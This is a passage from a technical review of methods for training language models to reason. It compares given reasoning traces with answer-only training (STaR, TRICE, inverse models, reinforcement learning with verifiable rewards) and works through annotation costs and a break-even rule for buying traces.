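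Choosing good problems can matter more than trimming the traces. Ye and colleagues trained on three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Replacing easy problems with past AIME problems raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 16 points, to 51.5%. In s1, training on 1,000 traces spread evenly over subjects but not selected for difficulty left accuracy unchanged at 26.7%.

Selecting for difficulty usually means having strong models attempt every question or write a complete trace for each one. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, use only the start of each trace. They add random noise to the student's weights and measure its loss on the first 100 tokens, where a trace usually restates the problem. A high loss indicates a hard question. To get variety, they group the hard examples by their loss on the first 1,000 tokens at several altered versions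 of the model, then sample across the groups. On medical and maths data, this beat other selection methods by up to 1.7% and was 91% more token-efficient. A team could therefore have a teacher write the first 1,000 tokens of each candidate trace and finish only the selected ones, some of which run to tens of thousands of tokens.

### What an annotator should write

For a student that already knows the subject, the annotator's main job is to show how one step leads to the next. The trace should state what the problem asks, keep the steps in order and end with an answer. It should also include some checks and corrected mistakes. In the cookie problem, an annotator might write 4 × 12 = 48, notice that each batch is two dozen, and correct the total to 96. Ye and colleagues compared five grades of solution to the same 500 problems. Students trained on the best-organised and most thoroughly checked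 solutions scored about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than those trained on bare lists of steps. These students also wrote more, so extra test-time computation may explain part of the gain.

The annotator can leave out stock phrases such as "wait", repeated checks of the same result, and questions the student already solves. Discarding every trace with a wrong final answer also seems unnecessary, and it may remove the hardest questions. This advice is less safe when the subject is new to the student, because the student has to learn the facts and calculations from the traces. Nearly all of these experiments used maths and traces written by models, so it is uncertain how well the advice applies to people writing traces in other fields.

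## Learning to reason from answers alone

A model can learn to reason from a dataset that contains only questions and answers. The model writes its own reasoning traces for the questions, a program checks each trace's final answer against the label, and the model then trains on the traces that end in the right answer. Like a model trained on given traces, it writes steps before it answers, so comparing the two shows what given traces add to the labels, largely without confounding from differences in test-time computation.

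### Keeping the traces that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a training loop on this idea:

1. Show the model a few worked examples (ten, for instance) and have it write a trace and an answer for each training question.
2. Keep the traces whose answers match the labels.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the right answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. If the new trace ends in the right answer, keep it without the hint.
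4. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on all the kept traces.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the fine-tuned model until accuracy stops rising.

Rejection sampling means drawing attempts and discarding the wrong ones, without using the hints. The table gives accuracy in percent for GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
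| Answer-only training | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | **72.5** | **10.7** |

With hints, STaR ended up training on 86.7% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 28.7% of the GSM8K ones. It still needed labels for the other questions, because the labels were used to identify which traces to discard. STaR therefore reached higher accuracy than answer-only training with the same number of labels, but the experiment has no learning curves to show how many fewer labels it could use to reach the same accuracy.

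On sums of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, while answer-only training on 10,000 examples reached 76.3%. The comparison favours STaR because it used more labels, drawing 10,000 questions per round from a pool of 50,000.

### How often the model has to succeed

All these methods depend on the model sometimes succeeding. If it solves a question with probability $p$ on each attempt and makes $K$ independent attempts, the probability of at least one usable trace is

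$$1 - (1-p)^K.$$

| Success rate $p$ | Chance of a usable trace, 8 attempts | 64 attempts | Average attempts per usable trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.6% | nearly 100% | 2 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% | 20 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 1,000 |

GPT-2 could not start the STaR loop even on arithmetic. If $p$ is zero, more attempts cannot help. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal proof of this by Davis and Recht. Theoretical results are more encouraging when the model already gives good traces a reasonable probability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes a result by Jia and colleagues that, in some settings, learning from answer rewards is harder than learning from supervised steps by at most a polynomial factor in the sequence length. This loosely resembles the theorem that limits how many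 more answers than traces a learner needs.

Hints help with questions where $p$ is very small, because a model given the answer only has to find steps that lead to it. GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from below 1% to 32% after one round with hints. Without hints, it learned addition one number length at a time. But on GSM8K, hints supplied traces for only 0.5% of the questions, perhaps because a single number gives little information about the steps that lead to it.

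A stronger model can also use a hint to write the traces. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to write database queries. When every attempt at a question fails, a teacher with access to privileged information writes traces for it. A program runs the final query and keeps the trace only if the result is right, and a filter removes traces that reveal the privileged information. For easier questions, the model trains on its own correct traces.

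### Treating the trace as a hidden variable

Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, argue that STaR neglects hard questions because of the quantity it maximises. Their method, TRICE, treats the trace as a hidden variable that connects the question to the answer. With $x_n$ and $y_n$ as the $n$-th question and answer, and $r$ as any trace the model could write, it maximises

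$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \sum_r p_\theta(r \mid x_n)\, p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n, r).$$

The last factor is 1 if the trace ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The inner sum is therefore the success rate $p$ on that question, and TRICE maximises the average of $\log p$. STaR approximately maximises the average of $p$ itself. Raising a success rate from 0.001 to 0.002 adds 0.001 to STaR's total and 0.69 to TRICE's. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.501 also adds 0.001 to STaR's total, but only 0.002 to TRICE's.

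For one question, the gradient of TRICE's objective is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta(r \mid x, y)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big].$$

This is the usual fine-tuning gradient, averaged over the model's own successful traces. To approximate it, TRICE stores one trace per question, which the model initially writes with the answer as a hint. Each time the question comes up in training, the model writes a new trace without the hint, which replaces the stored one if it is correct. The model then trains on the stored trace, provided that trace is correct, so a question it rarely solves can still contribute each time it comes up. A refinement of the method also trains the model to make wrong attempts less likely.

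Phan and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They left its weights unchanged and trained only a series of vectors placed before each question.

| Method | Traces in the training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only training | none | 19.4% |
| Training on given traces | written by people | 58.6% |
| STaR | the model's own | 53.5% |
| TRICE | the model's own | 74.7% |
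| Rejection sampling, four attempts per question | the model's own | **77.9%** |

Answer-only training scored 39 points below training on given traces, but TRICE, using the same answer labels, scored 16 points above training on given traces. A lack of information in the labels therefore doesn't explain this model's low answer-only score. Some of the difference comes from test-time computation. Phan and colleagues suggest that training on people's traces did worse than TRICE because most of the loss goes toward matching the wording of the traces. This fits the evidence that some student models learn better from traces in their own style.

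When labels are scarce, training a model on traces it wrote itself does not always help. On BIG-Bench Hard, which has 27 varied tasks with about 150 training questions each, answer-only training averaged 70.4%. Among the methods that use the model's own traces, STaR scored 62.0%, rejection sampling 64.6% and TRICE 72.8%. Phan and colleagues found that the model trained with STaR had almost memorised one set of traces, so it would probably write the same ones in the next round. Starting TRICE from three worked examples written by people raised its score to 76.7%.

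### A second model that reasons from the answer

In October 2026, Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a separate model to write traces from questions and their answers. The method begins with a reasoning model that can already solve some of the questions, and has three stages:

1. The reasoning model attempts each question 32 times. The inverse model learns to reproduce the successful traces when given the question and the answer. An extra loss term trains it to give successful traces a higher probability than failed ones, because otherwise it tends to ignore the answer.
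2. The inverse model writes one trace for each question in the dataset, which can be a new one. The trace passes if the reasoning model reaches the right answer after reading it. Questions that the reasoning model always solves are left out.
3. The reasoning model trains on these traces, alone or mixed with its own successful ones. Afterwards, it answers questions without the inverse model.

Korman used Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, after reinforcement learning had stopped improving its accuracy. "Hard" questions are those it solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. The table shows the percentage of questions solved at least once in the stated number of attempts. Training used new questions for Countdown and the original training questions for GSM8K.

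| Further training | Countdown, hard, 1 attempt | Countdown, hard, 32 attempts | GSM8K, hard, 1 attempt | GSM8K, all, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 64 | 7 | **82** |
| Rejection sampling | 13 | 75 | 13 | 81 |
| Inverse model's traces | 19 | **85** | **15** | 76 |
| More reinforcement learning | **23** | 79 | not tested | not tested |

Rejection sampling is a fairer baseline than the untrained model, because the hard questions are defined as those the untrained model did badly on. The inverse model clearly outperforms rejection sampling on Countdown, but its advantage is small on GSM8K, where overall accuracy fell. A Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which gives the inverse model much more information than the single number in a GSM8K answer.

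The reasoning model never solved 17% of the new Countdown questions, so rejection sampling would have had no traces to train on for them. The inverse model produced usable traces for 30% of those unsolved questions. Korman did not test answer-only training, so the experiment does not show how the two methods compare in the number of examples they need.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Checking only the answer lets some unsound traces through. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 30% of five-choice questions and guesses at random on the rest. It gets 30% right by reasoning and another 70% × 0.2 = 14% by luck, so about a third of the traces that pass are unsound. If it reasons soundly on only 5% of the questions, the unsound share is 79%. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes/no questions are especially prone to this.

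Hints add another risk, which is that a trace may end with the right answer without reasoning that leads to it. In one method that Phan and colleagues tried and rejected, a model that knew the answer learned to reason as if it didn't, then state the right answer at the end. A trace can also pass Korman's check just by repeating the answer. The hindsight traces in the dementia experiments may have done harm for a similar reason.

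Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version started from five worked examples and trained on its own traces that reached the right answer. Another trained on the solutions written by people. Each version wrote 96 solutions per test question, and either a majority vote or a reward model (a separate model trained to judge solutions) chose the final one. For each version, people checked the steps of 200 solutions with right answers for errors.

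| Training data | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| People's solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| People's solutions | Reward model trained on step labels | **14.1%** | **3.5%** |

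Training on answers alone produced nearly as many correct final answers as training on full solutions, though it used only one to four label tokens per question instead of hundreds. When each model wrote only its most likely solution, the one trained on answers made fewer final-answer errors (36.4% against 41.1%). But it seemed to reach more of its right answers through faulty steps. One of its solutions included the statement "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right total. This difference is uncertain because the people checking the steps often disagreed.

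Step labels added little to final-answer labels in this experiment. Annotators produced them by marking the first serious mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. The reward model trained on final answers had learned to recognise sound steps, and its judgements matched the step labels 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that wrong steps rarely lead to right answers in maths, unlike in some other fields. Final-answer feedback is therefore safer where a reliable check exists and the user does not need to rely on the steps.

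### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also trains a model on its own attempts, but the model writes new attempts throughout training and learns from the wrong ones as well as the right ones. In GRPO, a common version, the model might write eight attempts at a question. A program gives each attempt 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then subtracts the group's average. If two of the eight are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts get +0.75 and the wrong ones get −0.25. GRPO then rescales these values and uses them to update the model, making the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

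If all eight attempts fail or all succeed, every value is zero and the question has no effect on the update. At $p = 0.001$, this happens in more than 99% of groups. Very easy questions are almost as uninformative. This may explain why *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found that medium-difficulty questions gave the best average results for a fixed number of attempts.

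Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, compared reinforcement learning with one round of rejection sampling. They had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt each of 7,500 maths questions 256 times, then fine-tuned it on up to eight correct attempts per question. This raised its test accuracy only from 62.6% to 63.4%, while reinforcement learning on the same questions raised it to 74.8%. Fine-tuning the original model on correct traces from the reinforcement-trained model gave 74.2%. The reinforcement-trained model's traces were therefore better for training, even though both sets ended in right answers.

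Reinforcement learning from answers alone can also work better than fine-tuning on given traces. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model on the 1,000 s1 questions, with 60 held out for validation. The model averaged 16.6% on competition maths after fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 24.5% after reinforcement learning from the answers. This fits the evidence that some models learn poorly from a strong model's long traces.

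### Training on one labelled question

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, reduced the training set to a single question. The task is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and the label is 12.8. Training on this question raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 74.0%, close to the 75.2% it reached when trained on 1,209 questions that included this one.

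Wang and colleagues needed labels for the whole set to find the question, because they first trained on all 1,209 questions and looked for those on which accuracy varied most. But 12 of the 14 questions they tried individually gave gains of 28 to 38 points, so the choice mattered less than this search suggests. The other two had a wrong label or were too difficult for the model.

Wang and colleagues then changed the label or removed the reward. The table gives the best MATH500 score for each training signal. They report 74.8% for the original label, slightly more than the 74.0% in their comparison of questions.

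| Training signal | MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Original label, 12.8 | **74.8%** |
| More accurate label, 12.7 | 73.4% |
| Wrong label that the model sometimes gives, 4 | 57.0% |
| Wrong label that the model cannot guess, 929725 | 64.4% |
| No reward, only a term that encourages varied output | 63.4% |

Without any reward, the score still rose by 27.4 points, about 70% of the gain with the original label, so most of the gain cannot have come from the label. Before training, the model sometimes repeated a meaningless word and never gave a final answer. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to fixing such formatting problems, whether the model was trained on one question or the full set.

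The effect was much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% with one question and to 43.2% with the full set. For a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on the full set worked clearly better than training on one question. A single label can be enough when a model already has the skill but rarely uses it. These results do not show that one label could teach an unfamiliar task.

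### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do. They counted a question as solved if any of $k$ attempts was right. Reinforcement-trained models did better when $k$ was small, but the original models overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one maths test, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model led the reinforcement-trained version by about 9 points at $k = 128$.

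Training can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of questions it solves at least once in many attempts. Suppose a model solves one question with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these to 0.95 and 0. Average accuracy rises from 26% to 47.5%, but the share of questions solved within 256 attempts falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern. Accuracy rose substantially on moderately difficult questions but barely on the hardest, some of which the model stopped solving altogether.

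*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that this decline can hide real learning. It tracked only the questions that the original model failed in all 256 attempts, and found that some became solvable during training, including on a test from outside the training data. But a model can fail 256 times on a question it is able to solve. If its chance of success on each attempt is $p = 0.001$, it fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time.

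*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new skills by making a model more reliable at the steps they require. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, it solves the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, it solves the whole problem 35% of the time. Whether this counts as learning a new skill or getting better at old ones depends partly on how "new skill" is defined.

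Evidence from the models' internals is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* found 13 internal features related to reasoning that appeared only during reinforcement learning. But *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping how it internally represents arithmetic errors.

The number of labels needed depends more on how often the model already succeeds than on how this dispute is resolved. Reinforcement learning can improve a model with very few labels if it already succeeds occasionally, but a model that almost never succeeds needs outside help, such as a teacher's traces. Kim and colleagues found that distillation let a student solve more questions over many attempts only when the teacher's traces contained knowledge that the student lacked.

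### Starting with a small set of traces

Training on some traces before reinforcement learning can raise the model's initial success rate. If the rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts rises from 0.8% to 34%. According to *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), strong reasoning systems almost always begin this way.

The traces can cover a different subject from the reinforcement learning questions. In *Warm Up Before You Train*, Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on long traces for 4,500 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on maths questions and tested it on MATH500.

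| Logic traces first | Labelled maths questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 43.8% |
| No | 100 | 57.8% |
| No | 7,500 | 63.2% |
| Yes | 0 | 54.0% |
| Yes | 100 | **64.5%** |

A model first trained on the logic traces reached about the same accuracy with 100 maths questions as a model without that training reached with 7,500. The true reduction may be less than 75-fold, because Shrestha and colleagues tested no training-set sizes between 100 and 7,500, and a smaller set without the traces might have done almost as well. The count of 100 also leaves out the 4,500 logic traces, though a developer could reuse the model trained on them for other subjects. Starting from that model improved the final results in programming and physics too. In history, which depends more on recall, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 14.8 points without the logic traces and 10.8 points with them.

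The reasoning in the traces mattered, not just the practice with puzzles. When a different teacher wrote short solutions to the puzzles, the student's maths accuracy fell to 11%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a similar difference with Llama-3.2-3B. The model improved substantially from reinforcement learning on scarce data only after it had been fine-tuned on traces. Fine-tuning on the same kind of data without the traces gave no such benefit.

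A model can also train on reasoning traces and answers together. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) combines reinforcement learning on answer-only questions with training on as few as 128 randomly chosen traces. The method gives the traces less weight as training proceeds to limit overfitting.

### Fewer labels, more attempts

These methods replace labels with generated attempts. Uesato and colleagues generated 96 attempts at each of about 7,100 training questions, or roughly 680,000 per round, to avoid using the dataset's written solutions.

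In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each training step used 1,024 attempts, whether the training set had one labeled question or 1,209. Training on the full set produced its best MATH500 score after 1,160 steps, or 1.2 million attempts. Training on the sail question alone reached its best score after 1,860 steps, or 1.9 million attempts, about 60% more.

Korman's method generates its traces before fine-tuning starts. In the Countdown experiment, it used 33 traces for each new question, 32 from the reasoning model and one from the inverse model. All ten fine-tuning runs shared the reasoning model's traces. GRPO has to generate new attempts every time it returns to a question, because the model has changed since its previous attempts.

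Methods that rely on the model succeeding unaided need the most attempts on hard questions. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 0.05$, a usable trace takes 20 attempts on average, so getting one for each of 1,000 questions takes about 20,000 attempts. At $p = 0.001$, it takes about a million. Supplying 1,000 traces, one per question, would replace all of those attempts.

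## What traces cost and when they pay for themselves

Whether those 1,000 traces are worth buying depends on their price. A developer can usually raise accuracy either by adding traces to existing questions or by paying for more questions with answers. A question with only an answer costs less than one with a trace, so comparing how many examples each method needs is not enough to choose between them.

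### How long people take to explain an answer

Most measurements of human effort are for highlighting or copying text, which is less work than writing out steps. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, timed four annotators as they decided whether film reviews were positive or negative. In a separate task, the annotators also highlighted the phrases that supported each decision, on average 5 to 11 per review. For text of the same length, the task with highlighting took the four annotators 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 4.5 times as long.

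Zaidan and colleagues point out that an annotator has to find the evidence anyway to classify a review, so highlighting it adds little work. Their timings support this, since all four annotators were faster when they classified and highlighted at the same time than when they did them separately.

McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, found an even smaller increase in annotation time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judged whether a web page was relevant to a search query. Some also had to copy two or three sentences from the page to support their judgement. Workers who had completed at least 20 tasks took an average of 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, also report almost no extra time for experienced workers. Slower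 workers may have given up before they reached 20 tasks, so a new group of annotators could take longer. Asking for excerpts also made the judgements more accurate, even when the researchers ignored the excerpts themselves.

The e-SNLI dataset comes closer to written reasoning, though its explanations are short justifications rather than worked solutions. *e-SNLI* (2018) describes how workers highlighted the words that mattered in each pair of sentences and then used them to write an explanation, such as "Anyone can knit, not just women." *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of such datasets, lists the rules they followed. Each explanation had to make sense without the sentence pair. If the first sentence implied the second, the explanation had to justify every part of the second that did not appear in the first. The team also searched the whole dataset for explanations that followed a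 template and had workers redo them, 11% of the total. A budget that covers writing each explanation only once would therefore be too small.

None of these figures shows what a specialist's solution costs in mathematics, medicine or law. In those fields, how much more a trace costs than an answer depends largely on where the answer comes from. A mathematician who has to solve a problem to label it has already done the reasoning, so the trace adds only the time needed to write it up. But if the answer comes from existing records, such as whether a patient later developed dementia, the label is almost free and all of the specialist's time goes into the trace.

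### Labels and highlights for the same annotation time

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared labels with highlights when annotators had equal time for each. They started with 1,000 labelled reviews from SST, a set of short film reviews, and considered three ways to spend additional time:

- label new reviews as positive or negative
- highlight the words that support the known label in some of the original 1,000
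- label new reviews and highlight words in them

The time estimates come from 178 Mechanical Turk workers who annotated the same 200 reviews. Labelling took an average of 141 seconds per review, highlighting 110 seconds, and doing both 263 seconds. Unlike Zaidan and colleagues' annotators, these workers saved no time by combining the two jobs.

The team simulated each amount of annotation time by calculating how many reviews it would cover and taking that many from the existing dataset. Forty-eight hours, for example, covers 1,229 new labels or 657 new reviews with both labels and highlights.

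The model, BigBird-Base, classifies text without writing anything, so it used the highlights only in training. For a review of $n$ words, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat r_i - r_i|.$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the annotator highlighted word $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat r_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly that word affects the model's output. The second term trains the model to rely on the highlighted words. Joshi, Chan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1.

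The table gives accuracy on other SST reviews, which resemble the training data, and a stricter score on IMDb, a different set of film reviews. The IMDb score is the percentage of reviews for which the model correctly classified both the original and a version that people edited to change its meaning. With no additional annotation, the scores were 91.0% on SST and 71.8% on IMDb.

| Extra time | SST, labels | SST, highlights | SST, both | IMDb, labels | IMDb, highlights | IMDb, both |
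|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 91.1 | **91.5** | 90.7 | 68.2 | **73.8** | 65.0 |
| 30 minutes | 90.9 | **91.2** | 91.1 | 68.7 | **72.2** | 65.2 |
| 5 hours | **91.6** | 90.9 | 91.3 | 71.6 | 72.4 | **74.5** |
| 24 hours | **92.4** | 91.2 | 92.0 | 71.6 | **73.4** | 70.7 |
| 48 hours | **92.7** | 91.2 | 92.4 | 77.1 | 73.4 | **78.7** |

On the familiar data, highlights did best when time was short, and labels did best at five hours or more. On IMDb, highlights did best at three of the five time budgets, and labels with highlights did best at the other two, including the largest.

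On three more sets of unfamiliar reviews (Amazon, Yelp and long film reviews), 30 minutes of highlighting helped about as much as 24 hours of either of the other two options. Joshi, Chan and colleagues conclude that highlighting suits small budgets, while new labels, with or without highlights, suit larger ones.

The evidence for the small budgets is weak. Ten minutes covers just 5 highlighted reviews and 30 minutes covers 16, and it is hard to see how 16 highlighted reviews could teach a model as much as 615 new labels. Adding the second loss term may have changed the training by itself, which a version with random highlights could have tested. The IMDb scores also varied a great deal between the three runs of each version, with standard deviations of up to 17 points. And the highlights-only scores for 24 and 48 hours are identical to the last digit, so one of those rows is probably not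 a separate measurement. (All 1,000 original reviews would take only about 31 hours to highlight.)

The experiment is more useful as evidence that the value of explanations depends on the test data. A developer who tests only on data like the training set could conclude that highlights are a waste of time and miss a benefit on other data. The experiment doesn't settle whether the same is true of written steps.

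### What a teacher's traces cost

Ho and colleagues compared the cost of buying new questions with the cost of having a teacher model write more traces for existing questions. They assumed that a person paid $20 an hour could write 30 questions with answers an hour, or 67 cents each. For most of their work, the teacher cost 2 cents per 1,000 tokens. If one attempt used about 200 tokens, it cost 0.4 cents, and 64 attempts cost 26 cents, less than half the price of a new question.

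For MultiArith's 420 training questions, this comes to about $281 for the questions and answers and another $108 for 64 attempts at each question, which raised the student's accuracy by about 20 points. In their preliminary analysis, the options that gave the most accuracy for the money always included several traces per question. They also saved money by prompting the teacher without worked examples, since a prompt with eight would have cost roughly eight times as much.

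The same arithmetic works for any teacher. At an illustrative price of 10 dollars per million tokens, a 300-token solution costs 0.3 cents and a 5,000-token trace costs 5 cents. If the teacher reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts and the other traces are discarded, each usable trace costs 2.5 times as much. Further selection can add far more. Muennighoff and colleagues produced about 59 traces for each one in their final set of 1,000, so at 5 cents a trace, each one kept would have cost about 3 dollars.

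Whether a more expensive teacher is worth the price can depend on the task. In *Interactive Multi-fidelity Learning for Cost-effective Adaptation of Language Model*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) compared answer labels written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, when GPT-4 cost 20 times as much. On news headlines, GPT-4 was right 80.1% of the time and GPT-3.5 79.4%. On medical exam questions, the figures were 82.7% and 59.5%. Both models are now old, and the test did not cover traces, but it shows why a developer should compare teachers on the task at hand.

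When a trace costs 5 cents to write, checking it can cost far more. If a doctor charges 120 dollars an hour and needs three minutes to read a trace, each check costs 6 dollars, or 120 times as much as writing the trace. For 2,000 traces, writing would cost 100 dollars and checking would cost 12,000 dollars.

Ho and colleagues' results suggest that such checking does not always improve the student. For Date Understanding, people read the 170 teacher traces that ended in the right answer and found faulty or misleading reasoning in 47. The table shows the accuracy of students trained on all 170 traces, the 123 good ones, and a random 123.

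| Student | All 170 traces | The 123 good traces | A random 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | **38.7%** | 28.8% | 18.9% |
| 6.7 billion parameters | **60.4%** | 55.0% | 50.5% |

Good traces gave better results when the number of traces was the same, but removing the faulty ones lowered accuracy overall because it made the training set smaller. The test had only 111 questions, so the exact differences are uncertain. If the developer needs only accurate answers, checking a random 100 traces for 600 dollars may be enough to show whether the teacher is making serious mistakes. If people will rely on the student's written reasoning, the case for checking every trace is stronger.

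### The break-even rule

Let $c$ be the cost of a question with its answer, and $t$ the additional cost of its trace. To reach a chosen accuracy, answer-only training costs $n_{\text{answer}}\,c$ and trace training costs $n_{\text{trace}}\,(c + t)$. Traces are cheaper when

$$n_{\text{trace}}\,(c + t) < n_{\text{answer}}\,c,$$

which is the same as

$$R = \frac{n_{\text{answer}}}{n_{\text{trace}}} > \frac{c + t}{c} = 1 + \frac{t}{c}.$$

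If a trace costs twice as much as a question with its answer, then $t = 2c$ and the data ratio must exceed 3. The table applies this rule to the ratios Hsieh and colleagues measured, with every cost given per trace example.

| Dataset | Data ratio, at least | Answers only | With traces, $t = 2c$ | With traces, $t = 0.1c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 8 | $8c$ | **$3c$** | **$1.1c$** |
| ANLI | 4 | $4c$ | **$3c$** | **$1.1c$** |
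| CommonsenseQA | 1.33 | **$1.33c$** | $3c$ | $1.1c$ |
| SVAMP | 1.25 | **$1.25c$** | $3c$ | $1.1c$ |

At $t = 2c$, traces pay for themselves on the first two datasets but not on the last two. At $t = 0.1c$, which is closer to the price of machine-written traces, they pay for themselves on all four. In the last two rows, bold marks the cheaper option at each row's price. The ratios are lower bounds, so the two negative results at $t = 2c$ are provisional. With a larger answer-only dataset, the ratio might have exceeded 3. On e-SNLI, traces would still pay for themselves at $t = 2c$ if the true ratio were half as large.

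The threshold varies widely across the highlighting studies. Measured by time, it would be 1.07 for the experienced workers in the study by McDonnell and colleagues, 1.87 for those in the study by Joshi, Chan and colleagues, and between 1.6 and 4.5 for the annotators in the study by Zaidan and colleagues. Written steps would probably have higher thresholds than highlights.

A threshold calculated from prices can differ from one calculated from times. Joshi, Chan and colleagues paid 25 cents for a label and 35 cents for a label with highlights, which gives a threshold of 1.4 rather than the 1.87 calculated from times. They also report paying at least 16 dollars an hour, but at that rate 25 cents pays for only 56 seconds, and they measured 141. Workers may have left tasks open while they did something else. The actual bill is therefore a better basis for calculating $t/c$.

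The cost of checking traces also belongs in $t$. Suppose a doctor spends one minute answering each question, so $c$ is 2 dollars, and a teacher model writes each trace for 5 cents. The threshold is then 1.03. If the doctor also spends three minutes checking each trace, $t$ rises to 6.05 dollars and the threshold to about 4. Checking may therefore make traces too expensive for a project that could easily justify them unchecked.

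Like $R$, the rule applies at one target accuracy. If answer-only accuracy levels off below that target, then of the two methods, only training on traces can reach it, whatever the traces cost.

### Adding the cost of longer outputs

A student that writes a trace before each answer costs more to run. If it writes $k$ extra tokens per question, each token costs $p$, and people use it $N$ times, traces are cheaper only when

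$$n_{\text{trace}}\,(c + t) + N k p < n_{\text{answer}}\,c.$$

Solving for $N$ gives the number of uses at which the two methods cost the same:

$$N^{*} = \frac{n_{\text{answer}}\,c - n_{\text{trace}}\,(c + t)}{k\,p}.$$

Suppose a developer needs either 1,000 examples with traces or 8,000 with answers alone. If $c$ is 1 dollar and $t$ is 2 dollars, the examples with traces cost 3,000 dollars and those with answers alone cost 8,000, so traces save 5,000 dollars. But the trace-trained student generates 500 extra tokens per question. At 1 dollar per million tokens, these cost a twentieth of a cent per question, which cancels the saving after 10 million questions.

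A hospital that asks the model 20,000 questions a year would spend only 10 dollars more annually, so traces are the better choice. A website that handles 100,000 questions a day would use up the saving in 100 days. After a year, it would have spent 18,250 dollars on the extra tokens, so answer-only training would be the better choice despite a data ratio of 8.

If the developer puts the trace after the answer or trains on it as a separate task, $k$ is zero and the simpler rule applies again. But the data ratio may also differ, so the developer should use the ratio for the layout the model will run with.

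### When no more questions are available

The break-even rule assumes that the developer can buy more questions, but a hospital may have only 500 cases of a rare disease and no way to get more. The ratio then no longer matters, and the value of the traces depends on how much accuracy the model gains when they are added to the existing questions.

Which of two tasks benefits more from traces can depend on whether someone can buy more questions. If they can, the ratios from Hsieh and colleagues would favor traces more on e-SNLI than on ANLI. With a fixed set of questions, traces would be more useful on ANLI, where they added 6.0 points, compared with 1.1 on e-SNLI.

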